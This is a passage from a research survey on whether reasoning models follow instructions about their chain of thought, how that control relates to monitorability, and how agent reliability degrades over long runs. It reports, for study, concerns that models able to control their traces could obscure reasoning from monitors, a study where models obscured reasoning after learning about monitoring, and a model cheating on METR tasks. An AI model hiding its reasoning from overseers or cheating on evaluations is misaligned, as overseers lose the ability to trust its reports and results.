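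Even these low scores overstate how well the models follow instructions. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which most models would have used anyway. About a fifth of the traces produced without instructions already met the word limits. A model that ignored every instruction could therefore score about 8%. None of the six models reasoned in JSON or in capitals when asked to, though GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its responses. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

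Models complied less on harder problems. Kwon and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy with its reasoning compliance across the five sources of questions, and the correlation averaged 0.784. Five points per model is very few, but the correlation was positive for all six models, even after adjustment for reasoning length. Compliance in the response seems to have dropped too. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between response and trace shrank from 69.8 points on grade-school problems to 26.2 on competition problems, so compliance must have fallen faster in the response than in the trace. This is inconvenient for operators, who have the most reason to prescribe checks on hard problems.

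When Kwon and colleagues told models that their traces had broken the instruction and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Part of the gain came from second attempts that were simply shorter and so met the word limit.

One way around the gap between trace and response is to ask for the required checks in the visible output, just before the tool call. The agent is more likely to write them there, and a program can read them even when the provider shows only summaries of the reasoning. But the trace comes first, so the model may have chosen an action before it writes the checks. In that case, the checks would resemble reasoning placed after the answer, which Wei and colleagues found didn't help.

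### When reasoning hurts the answer

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about its answer. They ran models with and without chain-of-thought prompting on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. Thirteen of 14 models did worse with reasoning, and Llama3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent constraints, every model did worse with reasoning.

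Li and colleagues then read the cases in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then missed a mechanical limit, or when the model added something well-meant that the instruction ruled out, such as some English in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

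They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. After reasoning, the models gave less attention to the words that stated the constraints. This is consistent with the missed constraints, but attention weights sum to one, so some of the decline may just reflect the extra text.

The effect was already small in the strongest models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval, so reasoning probably does little harm to current models' performance on constraints this simple. For weaker models, a trained classifier that decided whether each prompt needed reasoning recovered much of the loss, bringing Llama3-8B back to 69.7%. When Llama3-8B decided for itself, its score stayed at 59.0%.

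### The first word of the trace

A model that can write its response in capitals presumably has the skill to reason in capitals too. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) attribute much of the failure to follow instructions about reasoning to how the reasoning begins, which in some models is nearly the same every time. When the prompt has no such instruction, the probability that the first token of the reasoning is "Okay" is 99.89% for Qwen3-32B and 99.52% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. When the prompt includes one, such as to write in capitals, the probabilities are still 99.40% and 98.48%.

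The instruction has only a tiny effect. Van Deventer and colleagues located the first violation in failed traces and compared the model's predictions at that point with and without the instruction in the prompt. For each model and task, the instruction made compliant tokens more likely, but their combined probability still averaged less than 0.25%.

Once the model has written "Okay", it seems to continue in the same manner. To test this, the researchers supplied a single compliant token as the opening and let the model write the rest, which substantially raised compliance in the text that followed. They also barred "Okay" and "Alright" as first tokens without supplying a replacement. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average compliance over eight tasks was 0.078 normally and 0.254 with the ban alone, while OLMo's rose from 0.029 to 0.225. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised these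 averages to 0.490 and 0.374. The improvement is large for such a small change, but it leaves at least half of the problem unexplained. The ban also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which people who run open models have but most customers of a commercial model don't.

The size of the improvement depends on the instruction. Three of the eight tasks add something to the reasoning: a marker before each sentence, a marker after it, or a number. Three restyle the text, into Spanish, capitals or leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits). The last two leave out a specified word or all first-person expressions. A compliant opening helped with many of the adding and restyling tasks, but it barely changed whether the model left out the specified word. This isn't surprising, because opening with "Okay" doesn't break an instruction to avoid some other word, and the model can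 still use that word later in the trace.

The two groups of tasks also seem to measure separate abilities. Across twelve models, scores on the six adding and restyling tasks had an average correlation of 0.61, and scores on the two leaving-out tasks had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the groups was −0.29, so a single score for how well a model controls its reasoning averages results that don't tend to rise together.

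### Training on minimal edits

Developers can also train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. Kwon and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate complete reasoning traces that followed such instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Imitation makes the model copy many incidental word choices along with the few that matter. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but it typically rewards or penalizes a whole trace without indicating where it went wrong.

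Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, correct only the places where a trace breaks the instruction. Suppose the prompt asks for reasoning in Chinese and an answer in English:

1. The model writes a response, and starts reasoning in English.
2. An editor finds the first violation, which here is at the very start. For simple rules such as capitals, the editor is a script. For languages, it is another model, GPT-5.
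3. The editor replaces only the offending span, on average with fewer than two tokens.
4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. After a few replacements the model keeps to Chinese. It then overshoots and gives the final answer in Chinese as well, so the last edit restores the English.
5. Once the response complies, the researchers train the model on the edited spans. They discard any response that still fails after ten edits.

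If $s$ is all the text up to a violation and $y^\star$ is the replacement, the training loss is

$$-\log \pi(y^\star \mid s),$$

which falls as the model $\pi$ becomes more likely to write the replacement by itself. A second term keeps the model close to its original behavior in the text between edits. The researchers either collected the edits once, from the original model, or kept collecting new ones as training went on.

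The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. No model had been trained on the new instructions, such as putting a draft answer between tags or comparing two approaches.

| Training method | ReasonIF | New instructions | Olympiad math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own edited traces in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses in full | 92% | 63% | 43% |
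| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Minimal edits, collected once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Minimal edits, collected throughout | 97% | 34% | 59% |

In the most informative comparison, training on the edits alone produced 87% compliance, while imitating the full edited traces produced 40%, even though both methods used the same text. Copying GPT-5 worked almost as well on ReasonIF as the best edit-based version, but it greatly reduced the model's mathematical skill. Reinforcement learning never taught the model to reason in JSON, probably because so few attempts complied that there was almost nothing to reward.

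Collecting edits throughout training gave the best ReasonIF score but only 34% on new instructions. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the later edits concentrated on the remaining mistakes in the six trained categories. A high ReasonIF score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an operator's own checklist.

A model may also follow a checklist without checking its work reliably. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft an answer, review it against the user's constraints and revise it if the review found a violation. The editor corrected faulty reviews as well as missing steps. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of its responses. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for the kinds of constraint it had trained on, but fell from 93% to 91% for other kinds. The reviews were the weak point. Of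 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one bad draft in nine. IFEval's scoring script can detect these violations, so a harness could run such a script on the draft.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

Some frontier models now follow instructions about their reasoning much more often than before. OpenAI measures this with CoT-Control, a suite of over 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark problem with an instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compares traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In its own test, the UK AI Security Institute found compliance rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends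 to reason more briefly, which would help it in any comparison that doesn't adjust for length.

One instruction in the suite is to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout, without mentioning this. On a physics question, GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to comply and reasoned in normal case. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols, apparently to avoid having to alternate case. Astra alternated from the first letter, as its trace had no fixed opening to break the pattern. All three answered the question correctly.

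OpenAI doesn't fully know why the score rose. It increased over the course of reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't responsible. In November, Pachocki and colleagues named training data written by other models as another factor that can increase control.

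The rise also coincided with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Plausibly, a model that relies less on the text can more easily change it to satisfy an instruction. When a prompt told Astra to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. An operator who gets such a model to follow instructions about its reasoning may therefore be controlling text that the model didn't need to reach its answer.

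As with monitorability, these scores may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November. The published scores also cover only question answering. OpenAI found that they correlate closely with results on the full suite, which includes tool use and coding, but researchers in this area have not yet shown how well an agent follows such an instruction over a long run.

### Steerable and informative reasoning

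Kwon and colleagues see control over reasoning as a way to make models more transparent. OpenAI would like models to score low on this kind of control, and it treats the rise in scores as an early warning. A reasoning trace is good evidence about a model partly because the model can't easily control what the trace contains. If a model can write its reasoning in whatever way a prompt requires, it might also be able to shape what an observer sees without being prompted to.

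Yakovleva and colleagues reply that an operator's control leaves a record, because someone has to state the instruction and supply the edits, and others can inspect both. This is a fair defense of the operator, but it doesn't cover how the trained model might later use the ability. The researchers acknowledge that developers could use the same training to suppress reasoning that matters for safety.

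Whether control makes traces less informative seems to depend on the type of control. Van Deventer and colleagues compared their eight tasks with six tests from the suite that Guan and colleagues built for *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI also used to measure Astra's monitorability. On a test that asks the monitor which theorems a model used, models that were better at adding and restyling were easier to monitor, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Models that were better at leaving out a word were harder to monitor (−0.55), as were those better at avoiding the first person (−0.37). A test for the influence of planted hints, on the same kind of science question, showed the same pattern more weakly.

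The other tests don't show it so clearly. On one about moral judgments, all eight tasks correlated positively with monitorability, and on two others the correlations were mostly weak. Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptive because they tested twelve models, several of which scored close together near the top or bottom of a test. They also cite a study by Haskins and colleagues in which models learned from documents about monitoring. Skill at starting each sentence with a set marker predicted which models would obscure their reasoning afterwards, but skill at changing the case of letters didn't. This conflicts with Van Deventer and colleagues' division, which counts adding a marker as harmless. Whether a kind of control is harmless or worrying may not depend on whether it involves adding something or leaving something out.

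Trace length makes the correlations harder to interpret. Longer traces are harder to control and, as *Monitoring Monitorability* reports, typically easier to monitor. Models that write short traces could therefore score high on control and low on monitorability even if neither affected the other. A tight word limit saves an operator money but removes some of the evidence available for monitoring.

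In practice, an instruction to add something specific creates the least conflict. "Name the log entry that shows the file is unlocked" leaves the rest of the trace alone and lets a program check the answer against the log. "Don't rely on your old notes" is much harder to verify, because an agent can stop mentioning the notes while they still influence what it does. The harness can delete the notes instead.

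## How agents lose consistency over long runs

An agent that checks the right facts before one action may not check them on its next attempt at the same task, or a hundred actions later in the same run. People call both inconsistency, but they need different measurements. Detecting the first requires repeating the task, because the agent may succeed today and fail at the identical task tomorrow. In the second, the agent contradicts itself within one run. For example, an agent at a simulated software firm sent a question to Mike Chen, then kept waiting for Alex Turner to answer it. An agent can have either problem without the other, since a program that makes the same mistake every time is still perfectly repeatable.

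### Repeating the same task

Benchmarks mostly report average success, which hides whether the successes fall on the same tasks each time. A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts. If the agent succeeds at task $x$ with probability $\theta_x$, then over $M$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\theta_x^{\,k}.$$

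Take two agents that both average 80%, and let $k = 8$. The first succeeds at every task with probability 0.8. The second always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds at the other half with probability 0.6. Their scores are

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1^8 + 0.6^8\right) \approx 0.51.$$

Among agents with the same average success rate, pass^k is lowest for the agent that is equally likely to succeed at every task. When the average is 0.8, the highest possible pass^k is also 0.8, for an agent that always succeeds at four fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

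Pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests on ten attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^k is more useful to an airline that changes each customer's booking only once.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both for 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support desks. The agent talks to a user simulated by another model, who reveals some facts only when asked. The agent has to follow a written policy and use tools to change records. A program then compares the database with the expected result, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the run. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The table sorts the tasks by how many of those attempts succeeded.

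| Model | Average success | All 20 succeeded | Mixed results | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on more than three times as many tasks. Their pass^20 scores are 46.9% and 17.6%. These scores are a little higher than the shares of tasks with 20 successes because the estimate gives partial credit for 19 out of 20. Astra also failed more consistently. It never solved 147 of the tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3.

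The repeats aren't quite identical, since the simulated user words its replies differently each time. It also sometimes makes mistakes. In an audit of 19,390 of its replies, two judge models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. These mistakes could explain some of the mixed results, but they seem unlikely to explain 408 of them.

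### Errors over many steps

A short calculation often serves as the argument that long runs must fail. Suppose that each step goes right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. The probability of getting through $n$ steps is then

$$\underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{n} = p^n.$$

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes 100 steps 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time.

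None of the three assumptions holds in real runs. Some steps matter much more than others. In the Alex Turner run, nearly all the actions changed nothing outside the agent, so a mistake in most of them would have done little harm.

Agents also recover from errors. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the probability of success becomes

$$\big[1-(1-p)(1-r)\big]^n.$$

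An agent that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and recovers from an error with probability $r = 0.9$ completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but never recovers. Poor recovery was a large part of the problem in Thinkingbox. On average across models, tool problems were the main visible feature of 79.9% of failed runs. These included badly formed calls, but typically a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent didn't recover, sometimes continuing as though the action had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent made a valid change, but the wrong one.

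Errors also tend to cluster. If one step in 100 goes wrong on average but the errors arrive in bursts of five, about 82% of 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors are independent. A simple formula that assumes independence therefore underestimates how many runs will be error-free. If the error rate rises during a run, the formula overestimates that number, because a rate measured on short tasks is too low for the later steps.

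### Leaving the usual path

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for such clustering in existing records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery. Across the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

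The 515 mixed pairs form a natural experiment, meaning that chance did roughly what a researcher would do by assigning treatments at random. The model and the task are the same in all three runs, so neither a weak model nor a hard task can explain why one run succeeded and another didn't. Lee asked whether the successful runs stayed closer to a *canonical path*, which he defined as the set of tools that appear in more than half of all successful runs at that task. To avoid circularity, he left out runs by models from the same family. If $T$ is the set of tools in a run and $C$ is the canonical set, the run's adherence is

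$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$$

A run that uses three of the four canonical tools plus one other tool scores 3/5. Skipping a canonical tool and adding a non-canonical one both lower the score.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence, on average, than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a success rate about 5 points higher. The pattern is broad but not strong, since successful runs were more adherent in only 59.8% of the mixed pairs.

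#### Deviations that lead to more deviations

One call outside the canonical set raised the probability that the next call would be too by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. This is fairly direct evidence that steps are not independent, though some of the dependence may be harmless, as when an agent reads five files in a row with an unusual tool. The effect was almost as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points).

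The gap in adherence between successful and failed runs was close to zero a quarter of the way through. It was still not statistically significant at the halfway point and became clear only near the end. Lee concludes that runs drift gradually and that a single early mistake doesn't decide them. His measure can't establish this because it records only which tools the agent uses, not what it does with them. Messaging Mike Chen would look identical to messaging Alex Turner. Messaging the wrong person early on could therefore decide a run but show up in the choice of tools only later, when the agent started trying other things.

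#### What the natural experiment identifies

Lee presents deviation from the canonical path as a cause of failure. He assumes that the random sampling in a run is unrelated to whether that run was going to succeed. This assumption is reasonable, and it fits the finding that the first tool call did not predict the outcome. But sampling affects everything about a run, not only whether it stays on the path. Misreading a file, for example, could make an agent both use unusual tools and fail, and the unusual tools would then be a symptom. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run might produce both adherence to the path and success. He proposes an experiment that would branch runs partway through and push some of them back toward the usual tools.

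The same doubt applies to his estimate that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would be as adherent as successful ones and would succeed accordingly, and nobody has tried restarting runs this way.

Lee also found that deviation mattered less in longer tasks, which doesn't fit the simple formula. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that longer tasks may give an agent more chances to recover as well as more chances to fail.

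### Making tasks longer on purpose

Long tasks in most benchmarks tend to be hard in other ways too, so a low score on them doesn't show that length caused the failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tried to vary length by itself. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Buying headphones under $200 has a length of eight, from searching to checkout, even if an inefficient agent takes fifty actions.

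They lengthen tasks in two ways. *Depth extension* inserts extra steps that an agent cannot skip, such as a permission check before a file can be changed. *Breadth extension* joins several independent tasks into one. If the original tasks have lengths $H_1^*, \ldots, H_s^*$, the combined length is

$$H^*(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H_i^* + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ covers the additional work of managing several goals. A simulated robot that stacks cubes and then aligns spheres, for example, has to check that it hasn't knocked over the cubes.

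Wang, Bai and colleagues collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply. Web agents collapsed after very few extensions to the task, and robot tasks became much harder almost immediately, while agents working on operating systems and databases lasted longer. These points of collapse aren't directly comparable, because one level of extension can add a single permission check in one domain and a whole extra task in another. Except in the robot tasks, the models ended up with similarly low scores once the collapse had begun, so a model's lead on short tasks was a poor predictor of its performance on long ones.

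Some decline is unavoidable when a test combines several tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks will complete all three only 51% of the time, even if it never loses track of anything. The shape of the decline is more informative. If the chance of success at each task stays at $p$, the chance of completing $n$ tasks is $p^n$, which falls fastest at the start. A plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that errors become more frequent during the run, or that the agent reaches a limit on its memory or number of steps.

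#### Seven kinds of failure

A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories by cause of failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider the last three in the table characteristic of long tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | A robot that should put a block in the *mismatching* bowl picks the matching one |
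| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
| Planning error | The agent deletes the backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | After an instruction never to touch the payments tables, the agent proposes a change to them |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
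| Memory limitation | Notices about who owns which file drop out of the prompt as the run grows |

Forgetting, where the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its prompt, is easy to confuse with memory limitation, where the instruction is no longer in the prompt. A larger context window can help keep instructions in the prompt, but it won't necessarily stop the agent from ignoring them. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "catastrophic forgetting" usually means that a model loses old skills during further training.)

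Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures make up a growing share of failures as tasks get longer, and argue that better base models alone won't fix them. Their main chart of failure types divides the runs by domain, not length, so it is better evidence that these failures are common than that their share grows. The chart also suggests that memory can explain only a minority of failures, since memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together made up 27.5%. The other 72.5% were problems with planning, instructions, the environment or accumulated errors.

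The labels are somewhat uncertain. On 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model reached 0.84 with one human, but it may have learned to apply the categories much as that person did, so the higher agreement doesn't show that its labels are correct. The tests covered only models from 2025, so the points of collapse have probably moved since.

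### State drift

What HORIZON calls forgetting often involves a rule that stayed the same, but agents also have trouble with facts that change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *state drift* for cases where an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in the prompt. The agent in the file-lock experiment that followed its old notes is a small example.

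The definition of drift excludes failures to retrieve information, so better search can't fix it. To measure drift separately from those failures, Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, in which the prompt always contains all the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of the 36 failures (44.4%) were drift. Drift was the most common type of error and occurred on about 5% of all the questions.

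In MemoryArena, a benchmark that tests how agents use memory across tasks, drift accounted for 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel, where agents more often failed because they misunderstood the request. In a small sample from a customer-service benchmark, drift accounted for 10 of 16 failures. These shares are best read as upper limits, because human annotators labeled fewer cases as drift than the judge models did. Agreement with a judge from another model family was also modest (kappa = 0.37).

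Drift seems to be worst when an answer depends on several changed facts together. It accounted for 10 of 14 failures on LongMemEval questions that combined several sessions, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a single updated fact. Turning on reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which went from 84% to 76% on 50 questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Reasoning may have helped more in the file-lock experiment because that agent mostly had to connect one fact with one rule, whereas these questions require a model to work out which of several versions of a fact still applies.

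Fan and colleagues then built a harder test, StateMemBench, from 234 conversations in which facts change over many sessions. For example, a research team might base its hiring on the amount of data it has to label, then revise that amount without mentioning the hiring plan. A program replays all the changes to compute the right answer, as well as the wrong answer a reader would reach by taking a shortcut, such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value. Some conversations test for the opposite mistake, discarding an old decision that still holds.

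Even with the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B each gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time. The conversations were at most about 15,000 tokens long, so a full context window doesn't explain the failures. When software around the model kept an explicit record of the current state, DeepSeek's score rose to 36.3%. Because Fan and colleagues chose conversations in which shortcuts would fail, the scores don't measure how often drift occurs in ordinary work.

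An early experiment with much longer runs supports the same conclusion. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business, in which each job, such as ordering stock or setting prices, is easy. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that derailed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant activity, and they rarely recovered. These failures didn't clearly coincide with the context window filling up. The models tested are long out of date, and Andon Labs, the company that made the test, has since released a second version.

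### Has consistency kept pace with ability?

Agents have become much better at long tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agent can't finish many such projects if it keeps losing track of them, so at least some of this kind of inconsistency must have declined. The score doesn't measure whether the agent would succeed at the same projects if it tried again.

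#### Task horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time that humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the humans' working time, not the model's, and does not mean that the model can do every two-hour job. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the times are for somebody new to the project.

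Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tests contained so few tasks of that length. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its estimate depends on how those runs are counted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

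METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

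METR also publishes an *80%* horizon, which is closer to what an operator needs. For GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes. The compounding formula can help to interpret this gap. If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, the ratio of the two horizons would be

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

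GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, so its success fell more gradually with task length than it would with a constant failure rate. It presumably failed at some short tasks and succeeded at some long ones for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

Part of the gap may be statistical. METR (2026) reports that its standard curve tends to be too shallow, and that for recent models, reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% or raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large would more than explain the difference between 0.18 and 0.32. Even an accurate 80% horizon is an average over tasks, so it can't distinguish the two agents in the pass^k example, which both succeed 80% of the time.

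#### Everyday work

Agents do less well on tasks from real workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured its coding agents' performance on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An operator can plan around this unevenness by giving agents the work they are good at, but not when agents succeed and fail at the same task at random.

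Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do reliably. Benchmark scores projected a best 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times his estimate from inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate from inside Google, which implies horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares similar models.

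These estimates are rough, and critics object that some real tasks are impossible. This matters a great deal at the 80% level, because if a fifth of the tasks that employees give an agent can't be done, no agent can succeed at more than 80%. Still, impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. In a separate test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

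#### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for changes in reliability. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics in four groups:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
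- *Robustness* covers tool failures, changes in data formats and rewordings of the request.
- *Predictability* covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

The agents attempted tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order. Most handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model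 can approach a task in more ways.

Part of the lag in consistency comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define it. If $q_x$ is the agent's observed success rate on task $x$, then over $M$ tasks their measure of consistent outcomes works out as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{M}\sum_{x} q_x\,(1 - q_x).$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half of the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, though most users would call that progress. Pass^k would rise. This definition suits someone who wants to predict what an agent will do, but under it consistency can stay flat while agents become more useful.

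Thinkingbox provides some evidence that consistency has sometimes improved faster than average success in newer models. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the average success rate roughly doubled, while the number of tasks the model succeeded at in all 20 attempts more than tripled. Among OpenAI's models, the average fell from 65.4% with GPT-5.4 to 61.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the number of fully reliable tasks fell from 128 to 82. With GPT-6 Astra, the average fell again, to 58.3%, but the number of fully reliable tasks rose to 231.

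GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate than Astra. It could be the right choice when a person checks every result and can start over, because it solved all but 45 of the tasks at least once. Astra looks better for unattended work, provided that the operator first runs each kind of task enough times to find the ones it always fails.

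## Finding the cause of a failed run

An operator who has run a task 20 times knows how often the agent fails at it, but not why. Finding the cause takes four steps. First, the harness has to record the trajectory, including the model's text, tool results and error messages. Second, someone looks for the earliest point where part of the agent's state was wrong. Third, they trace that error forward to the visible failure to confirm that it was the cause. Fourth, they change the part responsible and run the task again.

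Programmers debug conventional software in much the same way, but with a large advantage. The same input usually reproduces the fault, so they can stop the program just before it crashes, and they know that a fix worked when the crash goes away. An agent's model samples its output, and the websites and people it deals with also change between runs. A failure may therefore disappear without anyone having fixed it. If a task fails with probability $f$ and a change to the agent has no effect, $n$ reruns will still all succeed with probability

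$$(1-f)^n.$$

If an agent fails 60% of the time, four successes in a row are decent evidence of a fix, because the unfixed agent would produce them only 2.6% of the time. If a failure occurs in one run in ten, developers need 29 clean reruns to get that figure below 5%. They can save some effort by replaying the recorded steps up to the suspect action and sampling only that action many times, much as Mouseli and Moayedi did with their saved prompts. This measures how often the agent repeats the bad choice, but not whether the rest of the run would have succeeded.

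### Labels for types of failure

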